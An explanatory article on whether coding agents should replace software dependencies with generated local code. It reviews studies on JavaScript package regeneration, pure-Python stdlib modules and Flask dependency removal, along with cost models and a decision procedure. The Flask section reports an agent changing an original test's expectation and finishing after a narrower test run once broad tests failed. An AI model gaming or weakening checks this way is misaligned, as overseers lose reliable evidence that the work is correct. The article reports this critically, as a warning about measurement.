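By mid-November 2026, the number of known security flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

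When the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays steady, attackers still exploit about twice as many, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. These totals cover all software, not only packages, and attackers may not yet have exploited many of the newest flaws.

Finding a flaw in a package protects a project only if a maintainer fixes the flaw and the project then upgrades, and both steps involve delays. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Many of those reports are recent, so the fixed share should grow. Meanwhile, each report adds work for maintainers, and packages often have only a few.

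Projects are slow to upgrade even when a fix exists. CleanStart's report says that about 95% of the vulnerable components downloaded in 2024 already had a fixed version. It also says that the average number of known flaws in an audited commercial codebase rose from 280 to 581, while the share of codebases with at least one known flaw rose only from 86% to 87%. These figures apparently come from Black Duck (2026), which analysed 947 codebases. Larger codebases could explain part of the rise, but flaws seem to be accumulating faster than companies remove them.

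The surge therefore probably makes a package safer when its maintainers respond quickly and the project using it keeps up with releases. It makes an abandoned package more dangerous, because attackers can read about a flaw that nobody is fixing. The totals also don't show whether local code would be safer, since nobody publishes advisories for a date parser that exists in only one repository, however many flaws it has.

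## How well does generated code stand in for a library?

A project that stops using a package is no longer exposed to its hijacked releases or absent maintainers, but it has to supply the same functions itself. In regeneration, an agent replaces a dependency with generated local code that covers only the functions the project uses. Vendoring instead keeps the maintainers' own code. In tree shaking, a build tool leaves unused code out of the finished program, but the project still depends on the whole package.

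Earlier systems such as HARP and Lexo tried to recreate entire packages. In work published in July 2026, Singla and Davis had an agent recreate only what one project needs. They think this could become an ordinary way to obtain software.

### Replacing nine JavaScript packages

The nine packages range from very small to large. Nanoid generates identifiers, change-case converts names between styles such as `userName` and `user_name`, and chalk colours text in a terminal. Express is a framework for web servers, semver compares version numbers, and postcss processes style sheets. Lodash is a collection of general utilities, axios sends web requests, and zod checks that data has the expected shape. Singla and Davis paired each package with 20 public repositories that used it, which gave 180 pairs.

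Singla's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems* (2026), gives the fullest account of the procedure. Each repository first had to build from a clean copy and pass its own checks, which were mostly tests. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 then received the repository, its tests and the package's source code. A fixed prompt instructed the agent to find every place where the project's own code used the package, write local functions for only the behaviour the project needed, and change the imports to use those functions. The agent then reran the checks and revised its code when they failed.

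An attempt could succeed if the project's own running code no longer imported the package, even if a test or build tool still needed it or another dependency brought it back as a transitive one.

Singla defines a correct replacement by what the project's checks can observe. Let I be the set of inputs those checks use, and let B(R, D, i) be the behaviour of repository R on input i when it uses package D. A local replacement D′ is correct if

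B(R, D′, i) = B(R, D, i) for every i in I.

A replacement for nanoid can therefore leave out custom alphabets if the project never uses them. The definition also sets no requirements for inputs outside I, so a replacement can satisfy it and still mishandle unusual requests.

### What passed and what failed

Before the replacements, the 180 repositories passed 64,634 checks. Afterwards they passed 64,477 of them, or 99.8%, and 166 pairs kept every check.

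| Package | Pairs that kept every check | Generated lines the tests ran | Average transitive dependencies | Average size of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zod | 20 of 20 | 28.5% | 0 | 26 kB |
| nanoid | 20 of 20 | 85.7% | 0 | 0.5 kB |
| change-case | 19 of 20 | 92.5% | 8.6 | 0.1 kB |
| chalk | 19 of 20 | 35.3% | 2.4 | 10 kB |
| axios | 18 of 20 | 54.0% | 20.2 | 15 kB |
| express | 18 of 20 | 44.1% | 57.0 | 16 kB |
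| postcss | 18 of 20 | 72.6% | 5.1 | 56 kB |
| semver | 18 of 20 | 25.5% | 0.3 | 13 kB |
| lodash | 16 of 20 | 40.8% | 0 | 26 kB |

The number of pairs is more informative than the 99.8%, because a few repositories dominate the total. Eslint-stylistic supplied 18,285 of the checks, while four of the change-case repositories had only one each. A documentation generator failed 92 of its 192 checks when the agent replaced lodash, and those 92 made up 59% of all the failures in the study. Counted by pair, about one replacement in 13 broke something that the project's own tests could detect.

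The failures mostly involved behaviour that is hard to guess from the way a project calls a package. npm's semver, for example, rejects `2.0.0-beta.1` for the range `>=1.0.0`, because users have to ask for pre-release versions explicitly. In the web framework fastify, the agent's replacement compared some pre-release versions as plain numbers and got a different answer. In twilio-node, the replacement for axios sent requests by a different route, so a test tool that normally intercepts them didn't catch them. In the moleculer framework, the replacement for Lodash's deep-copy function didn't fully reproduce the original's handling of circular structures and binary data.

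The counts are more reliable than the explanations. Singla's list of failures includes several repositories, such as rtlcss and xlsx-populate, that passed every check in his own detailed results.

### Zod, lodash and untested lines

Replacing zod took more work than replacing lodash, even though zod had a perfect record and lodash had the worst one. Zod replacements changed 23 files per repository on average, compared with 10.4 for lodash. The tests also ran only 28.5% of the generated zod code, so the rest could contain mistakes that they would not reveal.

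This is a particular problem for zod, which is meant to reject bad data. If a replacement omits the check for negative ages, it still accepts every valid form, and only a test that submits a negative age would catch the mistake. Nanoid's perfect record is better supported, since the tests ran 85.7% of the code in a much smaller replacement.

Test coverage averages 53% across the nine packages, so the tests never ran almost half of the lines in a typical replacement. Singla also used 16,015 extra checks aimed at the package functions that each repository called. The replacements passed 15,982 of these, and 172 of the 180 pairs passed all of theirs. This is somewhat reassuring, but zod had only 522 of the checks, about 26 per repository.

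The choice of repositories also helped the agent, because Singla picked them mainly for their reliable checks and limited use of the package. Singla and Davis report that the replacements exposed 93% fewer functions than the original packages, and take this as a sign that projects need only a small part of what they install. That is probably often true, but a sample chosen for limited use can't show how common it is. Repositories that use lodash heavily may well be harder for the agent.

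Finally, the agent could keep changing its code until it passed the same tests that later measured its success. Passing them therefore couldn't show whether the agent had understood the package or only satisfied those cases. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than Opus 4.6, but a project with the same tests would still have little evidence about the lines those tests never run.

### The nanoid replacement in detail

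The replacement that Singla and Davis print for nanoid is correct for the project that uses it. It picks each symbol using six bits of a random byte, which divides the 256 possible byte values equally among 64 symbols.

Now suppose that the project wants identifiers made only of digits and lower-case letters, because people have to read them over the phone. That leaves 36 symbols. If the developer changes only the alphabet, the code will often ask for a symbol that doesn't exist, and JavaScript will put the word "undefined" into the identifier. Somebody will notice that at once. A programmer or an agent might then write this:

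```javascript
id += alphabet[bytes[i] % 36]
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder after division, so the result is between 0 and 35. A byte has 256 possible values, and 256 is 7 × 36 + 4, so the first four symbols each correspond to eight byte values and the other 32 to seven. This makes each of the first four about 14% more likely than each of the rest. Evil Martians' *Nano ID*, the package's documentation, calls this "a popular mistake".

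The harm from this bias depends on the length of the string. With six-character invitation codes, the most likely ones come up about twice as often as they should, which helps an attacker guess one. With 21-character identifiers, the most likely ones come up about 12 times as often as they should, but guessing one would still take an impossible number of attempts. A test that checks only the length and the allowed characters would pass in both cases. To detect the bias, a test would have to count how often each symbol appears in more than 10,000 characters of output.

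The correct method is to discard some bytes. A copy of nanoid's source in the repository of Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, shows how the package does this for other alphabets. The code reduces each byte to a smaller number, skips any number that has no symbol, and continues until the identifier is long enough. With 36 symbols, it would skip 28 of every 64 values and use about 37 random bytes for a 21-character identifier.

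A developer who calls nanoid's custom-alphabet function gets this method without having to know about it. The generated replacement doesn't include that function, because the project didn't need it. If the project's needs change, someone may extend the replacement without using the method, because its dozen lines look too simple to be wrong.

### Python packages rebuilt on the standard library

In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) studied a different kind of replacement. Their collection, zerodep, has 44 Python modules, most of which imitate a popular package. Each module is a single file that uses only the standard library and is meant to fit into existing programs without changes to the calling code. The collection covers parsers, web clients, retry tools and similar utilities, but leaves out packages such as NumPy, whose value depends on fast compiled code.

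People were much more involved in this study than in the JavaScript study. A developer first wrote a specification for the module. A language model, usually Claude or one of OpenAI's o-series models, then wrote the code, and a separate session wrote tests from the specification without seeing that code. When a module imitated an existing package, Ding and Stevens also ran the package and the module on the same inputs and compared the results. The developer resolved disagreements and reviewed the final version.

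They then measured speed, counting a module as level with the original if neither was more than twice as fast:

| Result | Modules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than the original | 19 | JSON with comments (75 to 115 times), YAML (6 to 7 times) |
| Level | 11 | XML conversion, reading settings files |
| Slower | 6 | PNG images (7 to 45 times), protobuf messages (6 to 72 times) |
| Depends on the operation | 8 | Two protocols for communication between AI agents |

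The faster modules mostly do less than the general packages they replace, which may support plug-ins and many configurations. But some of these gains would be hard to notice in a real program. The module that retries failed operations has 36 times less overhead than the package it imitates, but a program that retries a network request spends nearly all its time waiting for the network.

The slower modules replace compiled code. Processing images and binary messages requires a small calculation for every byte, which is slow in Python. The worst case was AES, a standard encryption method, where the pure Python version was 300 to 17,000 times slower than the package PyCryptodome. Ding and Stevens also wrote a version that calls OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program already installed on many computers. That version ran 1.5 to 8 times faster than PyCryptodome. But the project then relies on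 OpenSSL's developers for its encryption instead of PyCryptodome's, and its manifest doesn't list that dependency.

Removing the 39 original packages that Ding and Stevens examined would also remove 88 installed packages and end reliance on 128 maintainer accounts that an attacker could take over. None of the installed versions had a known flaw at the time, so the benefit would come from avoiding future problems.

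### Does a good specification predict success?

All 44 modules passed their own correctness tests. Ding and Stevens also tried generated modules on tests that people had written and the models hadn't seen:

| Module | Tests passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| YAML parser | 67 of 67 | Nothing |
| Settings-file reader | 53 of 56 | Unusual cases |
| Markdown converter | 80 of 110 | Extended or ambiguous syntax |
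| Retry tool | 7 of 36 | Different names and parameters |
| File lock | 0 of 13 | Different names and parameters |

For 33 of 40 modules, the human-written tests couldn't import the functions they needed, because the specification didn't set their names. Mismatched names would also break any program that already uses the original package. They would matter less in the kind of regeneration Singla tested, where the agent also edits the code that calls the package.

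Ding and Stevens conclude that a complete specification strongly predicts success and matters more than the choice of model. The results are consistent with this, but only five modules have usable scores, and there are no figures comparing models. YAML is an old and widely documented format, so models will have been trained on many parsers for it. The safer conclusion is that generated code does best where the right answer is already written down in detail.

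Simple modules took about ten minutes and one to three attempts by the model, while modules of more than 800 lines took over an hour and always needed a person to plan the design.

Singla and Davis describe an experience that supports the same idea. They needed to convert mathematical formulas from MathML, a web format, into the format that Microsoft Office uses. The existing converters raised licensing questions or needed a Java installation, so they asked Claude to write one. In an hour, Claude wrote 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests, and the converter worked on the first try with their examples. This is one anecdote, but the task was limited to about 30 relevant kinds of MathML element, and Microsoft's own software tools could check the output independently.

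### Removing packages from Flask

An agent told only to remove a package may do something other than rewrite it. Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, tested this in May 2026 on Flask, a popular Python web framework, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in an open-source harness called pi. In one run the agent could see Flask's manifests and lockfile, and in the other it had to find the dependencies from the rest of the repository. It listed the packages it could try to remove, 43 in the first run and 21 in the second, and then worked through them.

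The agent completed 37 of the 64 removals on its first pass and stopped at the other 27 because it saw no safe way to complete them. It completed those only after one of the researchers told it, once in each run, to remove the rest. Nothing in the study shows that those removals had become safe in the meantime.

Twelve of the packages went away as a side effect when the agent removed another one. For the remaining 52, Kitada and colleagues sorted the agent's methods into five groups:

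| Method | Removals |
|---|---|
| Removed or simplified the feature or tool that needed the package | 17 |
| Copied the package's source code into Flask | 13 |
| Wrote a local replacement | 9 |
| Used the standard library | 4 |
| Changed configuration, or combined several methods | 9 |

Only 13 of the 52 removals resemble regeneration, made up of nine local replacements and four that used the standard library. A count of completed removals includes both dropping a feature and making it work without the package, which are very different results. Dropping a feature is sometimes the right choice, particularly for a development tool that nobody needs.

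The agent was also allowed to edit the tests, and it did so in 57 of the 64 removals. Much of this was probably harmless, since new code should have new tests, and the agent created 31 new test files and changed only five existing ones. But in at least one case it changed what an original test expected. In another, after a broad set of tests failed, the agent decided the failure was unrelated to its change and finished after running a narrower set.

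Kitada and colleagues ran each condition once on a single project, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Their study is most useful as a warning about measurement, because in Flask the agent helped write the tests it then had to pass. Singla could at least count how many of the original checks still passed.

### Security flaws that ordinary tests miss

Neither Singla nor Ding and Stevens tested whether the generated code was secure. Their main methods can also easily miss security flaws, because they compare the old and new code on inputs that somebody thought to try, while attackers look for inputs that were overlooked.

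A function that merges settings shows how this can happen. An agent might replace lodash's `merge` with something like this invented version, where `isObject` checks whether a value is an object:

```javascript
function merge(target, source) {
  for (const key of Object.keys(source)) {
    if (isObject(source[key]) && isObject(target[key]))
      merge(target[key], source[key]);
    else
      target[key] = source[key];
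  }
}
```

The generated function works for ordinary settings. But in JavaScript, the name `__proto__` leads to an object whose properties nearly all other objects share. If an attacker submits the settings `{"__proto__": {"isAdmin": true}}`, the function follows that name and writes `isAdmin` onto the shared object. Any code that later checks whether a user has `isAdmin` set may then treat every user as an administrator. Programmers call this prototype pollution, and current versions of lodash guard against it.

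The agent in Singla's study could have seen such a guard in the source code. But it was told to keep only the behaviour the repository needed, and a guard against an attack looks unnecessary if no test includes the attack. It is unknown how many of the lodash replacements kept the guard.

Cryptographic code can also be unsafe even when its output is right. Two AES programs may give the same result for every message, yet one may reveal information about the key through its running time, much as a webhook check with `==` can reveal part of a signature. Comparing the output with the original package's, as Ding and Stevens did, can't detect this.

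The Flask study also involved authentication. Flask stores information about a logged-in user in a browser cookie and signs it with a package called itsdangerous, so that users can't change the cookie to pose as someone else. In the run with the manifests, the agent removed every package that Flask's main manifest declares, including itsdangerous. Kitada and colleagues report only totals for each method, so it isn't clear whether the agent copied the signing code, rewrote it or did something else. A test that logs in and out would pass even if the new code accepted a forged cookie.

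There is little direct evidence on how often such flaws occur in regenerated packages. Ding and Stevens cite a 2022 study in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's code for high-risk tasks had security flaws. This is a reason to test generated code for security, but we can't use the figure as a failure rate for regeneration because it is too old to describe the models of late 2026 and concerns code written for a new task without an original to imitate.

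### Upkeep without advisories

Security scanners usually compare a project's manifest and lockfile with public advisories. Once an agent has replaced a package with generated code, the package may no longer be in either file, so the scanner has nothing to match. The project then won't be warned, as the package's users would be, if someone later discovers a flaw that the agent carried over.

Singla and Davis therefore say that a project has to keep watching the original package. When a new release fixes something, a developer has to decide whether the fix affects the part the project recreated and, if so, change the local code. This requires a record of which package and version the code came from and which functions it covers. Without that record, a later developer may not know that the code replaced a package.

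Regeneration is attractive partly because it saves the work of following a library's updates, but some of that work remains because the generated code may itself need maintenance. How much depends on the code. A function that changes `userName` to `user_name` may never need attention again, whereas a web client has to keep up with changes in security practice.

The 13 packages the agent copied into Flask need the most care, because a copy keeps every flaw in the original, including ones nobody has found yet.

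### Does narrower code expose less to attack?

The best reply to these concerns is that attackers can't exploit code a project doesn't have. For example, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Nanoid package* lists three nanoid flaws that became public in 2026, and none of them affects the replacement that Singla and Davis print.

The most serious flaw came from a speed improvement. Instead of requesting random bytes for each identifier, nanoid requests a large supply at once and tracks its position in it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73086 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, when a program requested an identifier of length 2,147,483,648, the length became a negative number and corrupted that position. nanoid then read from places that held no random bytes. JavaScript treats a missing value as zero in this calculation, and symbol zero in nanoid's alphabet is "u". Every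 later identifier, including any used as a login token, was therefore a row of 21 u's until the program restarted.

An attacker could exploit this only if the application let users influence the length. OSV's *CVE-2026-73086* (2026) still rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.4 out of 10. The generated replacement gets new random bytes each time, so it has no shared supply to corrupt. Given the same length, it would fail with an error, possibly after reserving a lot of memory, but the next identifier would still be random. The other two flaws are endless loops in the functions for custom identifiers and in a separate version for programs that don't need security, neither of which the replacement includes.

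A local replacement also protects against hijacked releases. Attackers compromised axios on npm in 2026, and Singla cites the maintainer's account. A project that had already replaced axios would have avoided the attack, unless another dependency installed it. An attacker also gains less from a flaw in local code, because the same attack won't work on thousands of other projects.

These are real advantages, but nanoid is only one package, and it is a favorable example because its replacement is tiny and its flaws happened to be in features that the project didn't use. A fairer test would check how many of the past advisories for all nine packages concerned code that the replacements kept. It would also look for new flaws that the agent introduced. Singla himself describes regeneration as moving risk around, because it may remove old defects and add new ones.

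The packages whose replacement would remove the most dependencies are also among the harder ones to replace safely. Nanoid, lodash and zod have no transitive dependencies, so replacing one of them removes a single package. Express has 57 on average, so replacing it could remove many more. But Express is a complicated web server framework that matters to security, and Singla and Davis warn that both traits make regeneration riskier.

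### Licensing when the agent has read the source

Copyright generally protects the way a program is written but not the task it performs. A programmer may write a new identifier generator without permission from nanoid's author, but anyone who copies nanoid's code must follow its licence. Companies that want to be certain they avoid copying sometimes use a clean-room process, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the original writes the new program.

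Singla's agent had access to the package's source code, and its nanoid replacement uses the same 64 symbols in the same order as the original, beginning with "useandom-26T198340PX75px". The order doesn't affect how the function works. Nanoid's author chose it because pieces such as "26T" and "1983" help the file compress well, according to a comment in Chromium's copy. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to arrange 64 symbols, so the agent must have got this order from the source code or from the model's training.

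Nanoid's MIT licence lets anyone copy the code if they keep the copyright notice with any substantial part of it. The printed replacement has no notice. A lawyer would have to judge whether one string and a short loop count as a substantial part, but adding the notice is easy and would solve the problem in this case.

Copyleft licences such as the GPL have stricter conditions. A company that distributes a program containing GPL code, or code derived from it, generally has to release the program's source under the same terms. An agent that reads a GPL package and writes a similar function could create that obligation without anyone realising. Licensing is simpler for the 13 copied packages in Flask, because copied source code clearly keeps its original licence. Kitada and colleagues recommend setting rules in advance about where replacement code may come from.

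Hiding the source from the agent would help but wouldn't create a clean room, because the model has probably seen popular packages during training. It could have reproduced nanoid's alphabet from memory. The process behind zerodep comes closer, because a person writes the specification and the model works from that. Even then, nobody can show that the model has never seen the original, so a project that wants to avoid a copyleft licence should also compare the generated code with the package it replaces.

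## When should an agent reuse, and when should it write the code?

Generated code can often replace a narrow use of a package, but it isn't always the better choice. Both options keep costing money after the code first works, often more than they cost initially.

### Costs over the life of the code

In 2019, Cox described the cost of a bad dependency as a sum: multiply the harm of each possible bad outcome by its probability, then add the results. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, list the costs on both sides when an organisation chooses between buying software and building it. A similar list works for packages:

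- Cost of reuse = integration + updates + expected loss from bad releases
- Cost of bespoke code = generation + verification + upkeep + expected loss from its own faults

The expected loss from a bad release is its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause. A bad release may be hijacked or faulty, and the harm from a hijacked one depends heavily on the machine that installs it. When attackers hijacked the Python package litellm in March 2026, people could install the bad version for only a few hours. Willison (2026) lists what it would have stolen from a computer, including SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The harm would be much smaller on a machine that holds none of these.

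Suppose a JavaScript project has to read product names for a drop-down menu from CSV files, which store tables as text with commas between the columns. JavaScript has no built-in CSV reader, and the project doesn't have one yet. This table compares a new package with generated code over five years, with developer time at $100 an hour. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Cost over five years | New package | Bespoke code |
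|---|---|---|
| Integration or generation | $100 | $10 |
| Verification | Included above | $200 |
| Updates or upkeep | $500 | $250 |
| Hijacked release | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | None |
| Ordinary fault | 1% × $500 = $5 | 20% × $500 = $100 |
| Total | $805 | $560 |

In *The Era Of Bespoke Software?*, Yallin describes a typical fault in which a comma inside a value shifts every later column by one place without an error message. Somebody will soon notice this in a menu. If the same files feed the company's accounts, the fault might cost $50,000 instead of $500. The package would then cost $1,300 and the bespoke code $10,460. With the other numbers unchanged, the package is cheaper once a fault costs more than about $1,800.

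Better tests can remove almost all of the package's cost advantage. In the accounting case, if three more hours of testing reduced the chance of a fault in the bespoke code from 20% to 1%, the code would cost $1,260, about the same as the package.

The falling cost of generating code has already had most of its effect on this choice. If a developer needed eight hours to write the parser by hand, the custom parser would cost $1,350 even for the menu, so the package would have been cheaper before agents existed. Generation now costs $10, so making it free would save only $10 more.

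The choice also depends on the project's existing dependencies. If the project already had a CSV package, it would need to handle updates and carry the risk of a hijacked release anyway, so using the package once more would add only about $105, compared with $560 for new code.

Generating code can be a small part of a project's cost. In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) studied a 12-week project in which one of them, a software engineering professor, built a system that makes documents accessible to people with disabilities. Claude wrote the code. The project cost about $60,000, including $50,000 for the professor's salary and $2,000 for Claude subscriptions. The tests, automated checks, documentation and agent tooling came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many as the product.

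The professor's salary made up most of the project's budget, even though he read almost none of the generated code. Some of that salary paid for deciding what to build rather than for verification. The proportions may also be different for a single function, since this project was a whole application.

### Where the disagreement lies

Singla and Davis argue that the balance between reusing packages and writing code has shifted because attacks have made packages riskier to rely on and agents have made local code easier to write. A project also has to take a whole package even if it needs only one function. Ding and Stevens cite research showing that one declared dependency brings in a median of 8 to 10 transitive ones.

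Singla and Davis recommend regenerating a dependency's functionality when the project's use of it is small, stable and well tested, and having a person review the result. They consider regeneration riskier for frameworks, packages with subtle behaviour and security code.

The usual reply is that code has become easy to write but not to maintain. The newsletter writer madflojo imagines a company with six applications, each with its own generated code for checking email addresses. When one turns out to have a bug, somebody has to examine the other five, whereas a shared package would need only one fix. Until the applications agree, a customer might register with an address that the login page rejects.

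This is a strong argument for sharing code among a company's own applications, but a weaker one when only one application needs a small function. madflojo also advises against turning every three similar lines into a library. The two positions mostly agree on simple code that rarely changes.

They differ more on whether agents also make code easier to maintain. jedi.be's *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing* says maintenance becomes more manageable when AI can help a developer understand and update the code, but suggests that the cost of generating everything again may bring reuse back. Agents have been able to do this kind of work only since about 2025, so nobody can yet have five years of maintenance records for agent-written code. The upkeep figures in any comparison, including the one above, are therefore guesses.

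Yallin would decide by how much effort it takes to check the code. Regular expressions (patterns for matching text), configuration loaders and small scripts that connect other programs are easy to check, so Yallin would generate them. Date libraries and CSV parsers can fail without anyone noticing, so Yallin would import them.

Yallin would also import database connection pools, which keep connections open so that a program can reuse them. A bad pool may keep handing out connections to a database that is restarting, which can turn a 30-second restart into a ten-minute outage, and the fault might appear only in production. The same reasoning applies to cryptography, where code can give the right output and still leak a secret through its timing.

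This is the most useful test in the debate, but Yallin overstates two of the examples. Trying a regular expression on sample text checks only the samples someone thought of, and an attacker can write text that makes some patterns run extremely slowly. Yallin also writes that a generated CSV parser will have the comma bug "every time". That is unlikely for a well-documented format, given that the generated parser for YAML, which is more complicated than CSV, passed all 67 of its human-written tests. Both cases depend mostly on whether someone has written down the difficult inputs.

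Developers can also make code easier to check. In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that should always hold, and a tool tests it on thousands of generated inputs. For example, writing a table to CSV and reading it back should give the same table. Yallin argues that a good engineer can build enough confidence this way to replace some libraries.

Fewer people defend reusing small utilities. Nolan Lawson wrote blob-util, a set of JavaScript functions for handling binary data, which has more than five million downloads a week. In *The fate of “small” open source*, Lawson (2025) describes asking Claude to write one of these functions and getting something close to his own, though longer. He concludes that the era of small, low-value libraries is over, partly because browsers and Node.js now include much of what they did. One reader replied that these functions were often easy to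 write before AI, and that people had other reasons to import them.

### What to check in a package

An agent needs a specific package in mind to compare reuse with writing the code. Cox's 2019 checklist covers whether the package has clear documentation, readable code and passing tests, and whether its developers fix reported bugs. It also covers how long people have maintained the package, how many other packages depend on it, its licence and its own dependencies. A package's security history matters most when the package will handle untrusted input.

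Cox doubted that any developer did all these checks for every new dependency, and admitted doing only some of them for some of his own. An agent can collect most of the answers in minutes, so lack of time is no longer a good reason to skip the checks. But the agent should not rely only on the package's own description, because attackers now write descriptions to persuade models.

In *how i assess open source libraries*, Nesbitt (2025) looks first at how many other projects depend on a library, then at what the library itself depends on. He considers real-world adoption "the hardest thing to fake". Checking adoption is a good way to filter out decoy packages and ordinary bugs, but it doesn't protect against a hijacked release, since attackers prefer popular packages.

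Cox also advises developers to wrap a package in a small function or class of their own that the rest of the program calls. If they later replace the package, they only have to rewrite the wrapper. His example comes from Google Code Search, a tool for searching public source code, which he and Jeff Dean started in 2006. They planned to use PCRE, a popular library for regular expressions, until Google's security team told them about its history of memory errors. In one of their tests, PCRE also ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative.

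RE2's developers first planned to isolate PCRE's parser, then wrote their own, and finally replaced the rest as well. A wrapper made it easy to try each replacement. Google released RE2 as open source. RE2 shows that experts can have good reason to write security-sensitive code themselves, so always importing such code is too simple a rule. However, its developers had a specific problem with the existing library and a way to measure whether their version was better.

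### An ordered procedure

Before looking for code, an agent should write down what the function must do, including which inputs it will receive and what should happen to bad ones. It can then go through the options in this order and stop at the first one that meets those requirements:

1. **The repository.** Search for what the function does as well as for likely names, and read the function before calling it. Existing code may contain decisions the agent would otherwise have to guess, such as which time zone to assume.
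2. **The standard library.** Check the documentation for the language version the project runs. These modules need no installation, and Ding and Stevens note that their behaviour seldom changes much between versions.
3. **Installed packages.** Look in the manifest. A package that appears only in the lockfile is a transitive dependency and could disappear when another package changes, so the project must declare it before using it directly.
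4. **A new package or bespoke code.** Compare the best available package with the code the agent would write, using the questions below.

| Question | Points to a package | Points to bespoke code |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the package would the project use? | Many functions, or a use that will probably grow | One or two functions |
| How many unusual inputs are there? | Many, with no complete list | Few, with a clear specification |
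| What happens if the code is wrong? | Serious harm, or harm nobody would notice | A small, visible fault that is easy to undo |
| How well can tests check it? | Some faults appear only under attack or heavy use | Tests cover the behaviour, or there is a trusted program to compare it with |
| How often will it need changes? | Outside rules or threats keep changing | Hardly ever |

The agent should give the most weight to harm and testing, rather than count the answers in each column. In the CSV example, the parser stayed the same, but the answer changed with the harm a fault could do. If a fault could do serious damage without anyone noticing, a well-maintained package is usually the right choice, even for ten lines of code. If a fault would be small and obvious, the agent can write a narrow function and avoid the dependency. When the answers are evenly mixed, a wrapper makes either choice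 easy to reverse.

Before installing a new package, the agent has to confirm that it exists and is the right one, since the 2026 models that Churilov tested still invented some package names. Code that the agent writes itself needs tests for difficult inputs and a place where the next agent will find it when it searches the repository.

This order follows from the drawbacks of each option, but no experiment has compared it with other orders. It is a default, so an agent shouldn't call a faulty function just because the repository contains it.

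### When the agent should ask a person

Lulla and Zhang point out that older advice on buying software components relied on a human engineer to decide. A coding agent makes that decision itself, often without telling the engineer. If the agent asked about every function, the engineer would decide again, but this would take a lot of their attention. Davis and colleagues note that human attention becomes the bottleneck when agents produce a lot of code, and people who see constant requests may start approving them without reading.

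The agent should ask when a choice is hard to undo or depends on something it can't find out:

- The choice would spend money, open an account or send data to an outside company.
- The licence is missing, unclear or incompatible with the project's rules.
- The project would be built around a new framework, or the package would bring in many others.
- The code protects logins, payments or private data, and neither the standard library nor an established package does the job.
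- The requirements allow different answers with different results, such as which time zone an invoice uses.

For other choices, the agent can proceed and then report what it did. One sentence naming the new package or function, the rejected alternative and the reason would solve much of the problem Lulla and Zhang describe.

### Dates, identifiers, signatures and formulas

**Date parsing.** If a Python project already has a suitable `parse_timestamp` function, the agent should call it. Otherwise, `datetime.fromisoformat` handles most ISO 8601 dates from Python 3.11 onwards. If the files contain values it can't read, such as `2011-11`, and the project already has dateutil, the agent should use dateutil. It should add a new package only for formats that none of these can read, and should hardly ever write a general parser.

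Yallin's warning about dates includes the day Samoa skipped in 2011, which is more a problem of time zones than of reading text. Governments keep changing their clocks, so code that converts between local times needs data that someone keeps up to date. Python's `zoneinfo` module reads that data from the operating system or from a package. If an agent wrote its own table of time differences, the project's maintainers would have to update it after every change.

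**Identifiers.** JavaScript's built-in `crypto.randomUUID()` returns a random 36-character identifier. If that length is acceptable, the agent can stop at the second step. If links need to be shorter and the project already has nanoid, the agent should use nanoid. If the project doesn't have it, it is reasonable for the agent to write its own function in a dozen lines, because the built-in generator supplies the randomness, the specification is short, and the function will rarely need changes.

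If the project uses a custom alphabet, the agent should either install nanoid or write code that discards unsuitable random values, as nanoid does, and test how often each character appears. Otherwise, a simple change to the code can make some characters more likely than others.

**Webhook signatures.** An agent can verify GitHub's webhook signatures with a few lines of its own code instead of adding a package. Accepting a forged message could do serious harm, but the standard library already contains the difficult parts. In Python, the `hmac` module computes the signature, and `hmac.compare_digest` compares two signatures without revealing where they differ. The agent should never write its own HMAC or compare signatures with `==`.

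The signature covers the exact bytes that GitHub sent, so the check has to run on the original message before a web framework changes its format. If an agent gets this wrong, genuine messages will fail verification, so the mistake is easy to find. Using `==` doesn't make genuine messages fail, so a reviewer or an automated tool has to look for it in the code. If a service signs with a private key, the agent should use the service's official package or an established cryptography library.

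**MathML to OMML.** Singla and Davis needed formulas in OMML, Microsoft Office's own format, for the accessibility system that Davis and colleagues describe. The standard library had nothing suitable. Some existing converters worked well on their examples, but would have needed more vetting and raised licensing questions. Java was a problem because every copy of their cloud service would have had to include it, so they could have run fewer copies at busy times within their memory limit.

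Claude judged that a program could convert each of the thirty or so kinds of MathML element without an intermediate format, so the job had clear limits. The formats change slowly, and Microsoft's Open XML SDK could check the output. Writing the converter was a sensible choice in terms of breadth, unusual inputs and upkeep.

The tests are the weaker part of the case. A document can be valid even if a formula's numerator and denominator are swapped, and a blind student could not easily notice the error. Davis and colleagues report that some documents from the wider system passed accessibility checkers but had lost their meaning, though they don't attribute this to the converter. One remedy would be to run a rejected converter alongside the new one during testing, if its licence allows, and examine every formula they convert differently. Java would then be needed only on the test machine, not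 in the cloud service.

### When the alternative is a hosted service

A hosted service charges for as long as the project uses it, so Malo and colleagues compare the costs over a fixed number of months:

- Cost of buying = monthly prices + integration + administration + the cost of being locked in
- Cost of building = implementation + verification + migration + monthly hosting and maintenance + expected loss from failure

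One view is that a customer can credibly choose to build when the cost of building, adjusted for convenience, control and trust, is lower than the cost of buying. The comparison covers only what the customer needs, so a department that uses a screen recorder only to capture, trim and share clips doesn't have to reproduce the whole product.

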